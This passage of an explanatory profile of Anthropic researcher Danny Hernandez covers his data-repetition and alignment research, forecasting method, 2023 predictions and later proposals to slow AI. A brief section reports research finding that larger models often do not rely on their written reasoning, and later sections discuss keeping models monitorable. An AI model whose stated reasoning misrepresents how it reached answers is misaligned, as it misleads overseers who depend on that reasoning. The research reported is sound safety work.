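Later research supports the finding that large models are more vulnerable to repeated text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the harm grows faster than the number of repeats, and rises more steeply for larger models and smaller collections of unique text. Unlike in Hernandez's experiments, the harm does not fade after many repeats, probably because these experiments repeat the whole collection. In his, more repeats always meant a smaller sample, which eventually became easy to memorise. *Larger Datasets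 Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about collection size in theory, for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Repeated text can still be useful, because a model continues to learn from it even as the harm from overfitting grows.

### Alignment research

Hernandez is also one of many authors on papers from Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tests ways to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests whether models that write out their reasoning before answering rely on it. The researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably not relied on the reasoning. On most of the tasks they studied, larger and more capable models relied on it less.

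In August 2023, a month after that paper came out, Hernandez told the Clearer Thinking podcast that technical safety research includes several kinds of work. He described alignment as giving a model good values, or making it "a good egg". Alignment science measures how well that has been done, and the faithfulness tests seem to belong there. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, and includes research like that on induction heads. According to the show notes, he was then focused on alignment research, but he did not describe his own projects.

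He was evidently still at Anthropic then, since he talked about recruiting people to work there and defined human-level AI as a system that could do his own job and everybody else's at his company. The show notes put his time as an early researcher at Anthropic in the past tense, but that may only mean that the company's early days were over. Holden Karnofsky, who had persuaded him to work on AI, joined Anthropic in 2025. No later description of Hernandez's role has turned up, so it is unclear whether he still works there.

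## What has he said about where AI is going, and how has it held up?

In his 2020 interview, Hernandez described how he thinks about what AI will be able to do, a question that measuring compute and efficiency does not answer. In August 2023 he made several claims specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

### How he forecasts AI

AI experts disagree about how fast the field is moving, and people who have to make decisions now can't wait years to see who was right. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that he therefore tries to pass an "ideological Turing test" with each expert, summarising the expert's view until the expert agrees that he has it basically right. Someone who can't do this hasn't understood the argument, and may later regret a decision that understanding it would have changed.

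The forecaster then gives each view some weight, according to how likely it is to be correct. For example, someone might give 70% of the weight to experts who think an event has a 2% chance of happening, and 30% to experts who think it has a 30% chance. The overall forecast is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30% = 10.4%

People will choose different weights and may never agree on the result. Hernandez thinks they often neglect the easier question of how likely the event would have to be for them to act differently. He calls that probability a decision boundary. If a precaution is worth taking at a 1% chance, people who put the chance at 5% and people who put it at 20% can agree to take it.

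As an example, he said that a lot of science comes from great scientists like Einstein and Turing. What chance that AI could do the work of such a scientist, or help produce more of them, within ten years would make someone want to work on AI, 1% or 10%? People care about different time horizons and probabilities, but he thought they could make progress on this question quickly because they choose the threshold themselves.

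Koehler objected that a threshold can also depend on facts, such as what a policy would cost. Hernandez accepted that some questions were still open. His method seems better suited to choosing a career, where a lot depends on what the person wants, than to choosing a pandemic policy.

He also recommended deciding in advance what would change your mind. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI policy, had resolved to start once a computer mastered Go. Koehler pointed out that such an event might look less impressive once it happened. Hernandez suggested treating the resolution as an 80 or 90% commitment, because people who haven't made one tend to think they expected whatever happened.

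### The case for slow progress

Hernandez asked listeners in 2020 to take two views of AI progress seriously. The first was that more compute could suddenly produce something very powerful. He thought human brains were mostly chimpanzee brains scaled up about fourfold, though he acknowledged that people dispute this. If he was right, a tenfold increase in an AI system's compute might also make a dramatic difference, and nobody knows at what level that would happen.

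The second view is that researchers mostly measure progress on problems that aren't the most important. Advances as big as the Transformer arrive every few years, not every six months. If very powerful AI needs many more such advances, it could be a long way off. This is a good objection to relying on Hernandez's own efficiency measurements, because they cover only tasks where progress is well known.

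Among neglected problems, he most wanted to watch sample efficiency, or how few examples a system needs to learn something. Game-playing systems might need 10,000 lifetimes of practice to reach a professional level. A colleague who had to be shown everything a thousand times would not be much use, and for some tasks only ten or a hundred examples exist.

By 2023 he could point to progress on this, telling Clearer Thinking that larger models gained more from a few examples in the prompt. This weakens the complaint about the colleague, but it doesn't fully answer the case for slow progress, because a language model has already been trained on far more text than any person could read.

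### What he predicted in 2023

Hernandez said that the models released since about GPT-3 had been close to what he expected. This is hard to check because he didn't forecast them in his 2020 interview, and his own warning about people who think they expected everything also applies to him.

He estimated that GPT-3 had 300 to 600 times the effective compute of GPT-2. The step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT took about two years, and his rule of thumb was to expect another step of that size every two years if the underlying trends continued. He considered it a safe bet that Moore's law and algorithmic progress would continue at their current rates for 10 or 20 years. It is too early to judge that prediction, but algorithmic efficiency has so far improved much faster than he had measured.

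He was less confident in the trend in spending. He thought spending on the largest models had been growing about eightfold a year but had slowed to between twofold and fourfold. The most expensive models at the time cost perhaps $20 million to $100 million to train. At that rate of growth, training would soon cost billions of dollars, then tens of billions, which is what a new chip factory costs. Spending would have to level off eventually, but he expected commercial excitement to sustain the growth for at least a few years.

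Three years of such growth would put the cost in 2026 between $160 million and $6.4 billion, a range so wide that the prediction is hard to get wrong. Laboratories also keep most of the relevant figures private. Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 operations, which suggests that each cost less than about $500 million to train at the cloud prices Lohn and Musser used in 2022. The largest models may have cost much more.

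It is also unclear whether spending is about to flatten. A commenter on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, expected training systems that draw 2 gigawatts of power in 2028 and 5 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The commenter thought the next step would require an AI company with $600 billion in revenue. This is only one person's estimate, but Hernandez also thought the limit was how much a company can afford.

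He thought a lack of text was less likely to stall progress than the end of Moore's law, a lack of investment, or a lack of talented people to recruit. He did expect text to run out, and said developers were already using nearly all of the useful internet. He suggested asking whether models have environments they can keep learning from, as well as how much data is left.

This has held up well so far. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its models, so at least one leading laboratory lets its models learn from practice, roughly as he had in mind. Progress hasn't stalled either. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. None of this shows how much of the recent progress came from environments and how much from better use of the same text.

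### Jobs, and the 10% claim

Hernandez said nobody should recommend that people start training as radiologists or drivers. He expected AI to take over a task sooner if the task is valuable and well defined and there are many recorded examples of people doing it well. Radiologists, for example, have produced a huge number of scans with written reports. He put nurses at the other extreme, because they move things around and deal with people's emotions.

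Greenberg replied that people had long predicted the automation of radiology, but it didn't seem to have happened. Hernandez thought the technology already worked pretty well, and that regulation, liability and inertia were keeping radiologists in their jobs. He said AI usually makes workers more productive at first, and what happens next depends on how much more of their work people want. Nobody needs a hundred times as many scans, so hospitals would eventually need fewer radiologists. He thought entrepreneurs might be different, because the United States would gladly have ten times as many.

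It is too early to judge the career advice, because an American who started medical school in 2023 will not finish training as a radiologist until about 2032. His claim about 2023 technology looks weaker. If software could already do most of the work, with a radiologist only signing off on the result, hospitals should have been able to manage with fewer radiologists, though inertia might explain part of the delay in cutting back.

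He also thought some doctors and lawyers were at risk because their work involves a lot of memorisation, and models were better at that than at solving new problems. Work that involves solving new problems is now less protected than it was. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the computer scientist Dawn Song pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

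Hernandez expected AI to increase inequality, because it lets owners of capital replace labour and so weakens workers' bargaining power. He also expected people who are good at managing AI systems to benefit. He didn't think much of this had happened yet. In the longer run, he thought AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but within five or ten years.

His boldest claim, based on the growth in effective compute, was that there was at least a 10% chance of general AI systems that could do his job and everyone else's at Anthropic as well as they could within the next ten years or so. His point, as with the decision boundary he had described in 2020, was that even a 10% chance would justify a huge amount of attention, and he did not offer the figure as his best estimate. He said most people had thought this view was crazy three or five years earlier, but many would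 now give a higher figure.

Nobody can settle the claim before about 2033, and even then a single outcome can't show whether 10% was the right probability. But other people's forecasts offer some evidence. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared predictions of when AI will be able to do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, moved towards FutureSearch's more conservative forecast during 2025, but two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved back in early 2026. Coding is only part of the work at Anthropic, so these forecasts are narrower than Hernandez's claim.

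Anthropic went much further in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research was sceptical of this date in its post. But Hernandez's claim requires only a 10% chance by 2033, so someone can reject Anthropic's date and still think his figure was cautious.

### Safety, policy and slowing down

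Hernandez thought the case for giving academics more compute was clearer than any conclusion about when powerful AI would arrive. He expected academic and industrial researchers to drift towards different questions if academics didn't get more compute. He also thought people who had built chips could be very useful in policy, but he had not yet seen any working there.

Such people might also influence hardware companies from within. Hernandez said it would be "really amazing progress" if those companies signed a windfall clause, a promise to share their profits widely if AI made them enormously rich. He compared this to OpenAI's structure at the time, which capped investors' returns and gave everything above the cap to a non-profit. Koehler worried that anyone who gained that much influence would probably have helped to speed up AI hardware first. Hernandez answered that a similar argument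 would count against most AI research. He seems to have meant this as a reason to doubt the argument, but someone who wants AI to slow down could accept that conclusion.

When Koehler asked whether safety is part of making AI more capable, Hernandez described safety, capability and making systems cheap as separate aims that each get a share of developers' effort. He said the more effort goes into safety, the more likely a system is to be safe. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much effort is enough and what to do if capabilities improve faster than safety. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

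Hernandez was asked about that possibility, or something close to it, in 2020. He said that a world able to coordinate on slowing down AI "sounds amazing", but seemed so far away that he generally left it out of his thinking. Three years later, OpenAI's leaders were also doubtful. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

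By 2026, slowing AI development had become a serious proposal within AI labs. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories included Kaplan and Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

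Under the limits described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say where it should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that didn't.

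They proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which is closely related to the loss in Hernandez's scaling laws:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.0 per token gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. In 2023, Hernandez said that graphs of loss, or of an average over many tests, are "beautiful and straight", while results on individual tests are noisy and new abilities sometimes appear quickly. This suggests that a company could predict when a model would reach a perplexity threshold, but might not know which dangerous abilities the model would have at that point.

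He described the world of 2020 accurately, and the coordination he had in mind still doesn't exist. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools for it. But if he was planning six years ahead, leaving coordination out of his thinking was a mistake. It would have been a good subject for the kind of trigger he recommended, which could have been a public call from the leading laboratories for shared limits.

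Hernandez also worried about speeding up capabilities himself. When Greenberg asked about a shortage of training data, he said it was hard to speculate about because a solution would be very valuable for capabilities. He said he tries to advance safety more than capabilities, and doesn't like to talk about AI progress without encouraging people to help make it go well. He had been more open about data in published research such as his 2022 paper on repeated text, which gave developers a way to recognise when repetition was harming their models.

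### Why work on AI safety?

Many people argue for working on AI safety by saying that AI could cause human extinction, so anyone who could help has an obligation to do so. Hernandez thinks this argument makes people defensive, and that they then look for reasons the obligation doesn't apply to them. He said he had never really felt obligated. He found the work deeply meaningful, and considered that worth 10 or 100 times any sacrifice he had made, such as working on slightly less interesting problems.

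He thinks most people would help if the president told them they were one of five people who could stop an asteroid. Real calls for help are less obvious, because a project might need 500 people when 10,000 could do the job, and so no one feels personally called. He directed his appeal mainly at experienced people, including friends who had run companies, and told them to consider management or even a job that looked like a demotion. He said good software engineers and security specialists could be useful without AI expertise, and he also mentioned policy work.

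An obvious objection is that an employee of a leading laboratory benefits when talented people want to work there. Hernandez talked in the same interview about recruiting for Anthropic. Greenberg didn't raise the objection, and added that the work might pay well too. In a related criticism, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic, though not Hernandez, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while racing to build dangerous AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the statement.

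Hernandez's interest in recruitment doesn't make his argument wrong. He can speak reliably about how meaningful he finds the work, but that is not much evidence about whether joining a laboratory makes AI safer. People with similar fears have reached the opposite conclusion. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September because he was concerned that AI could cause human extinction.
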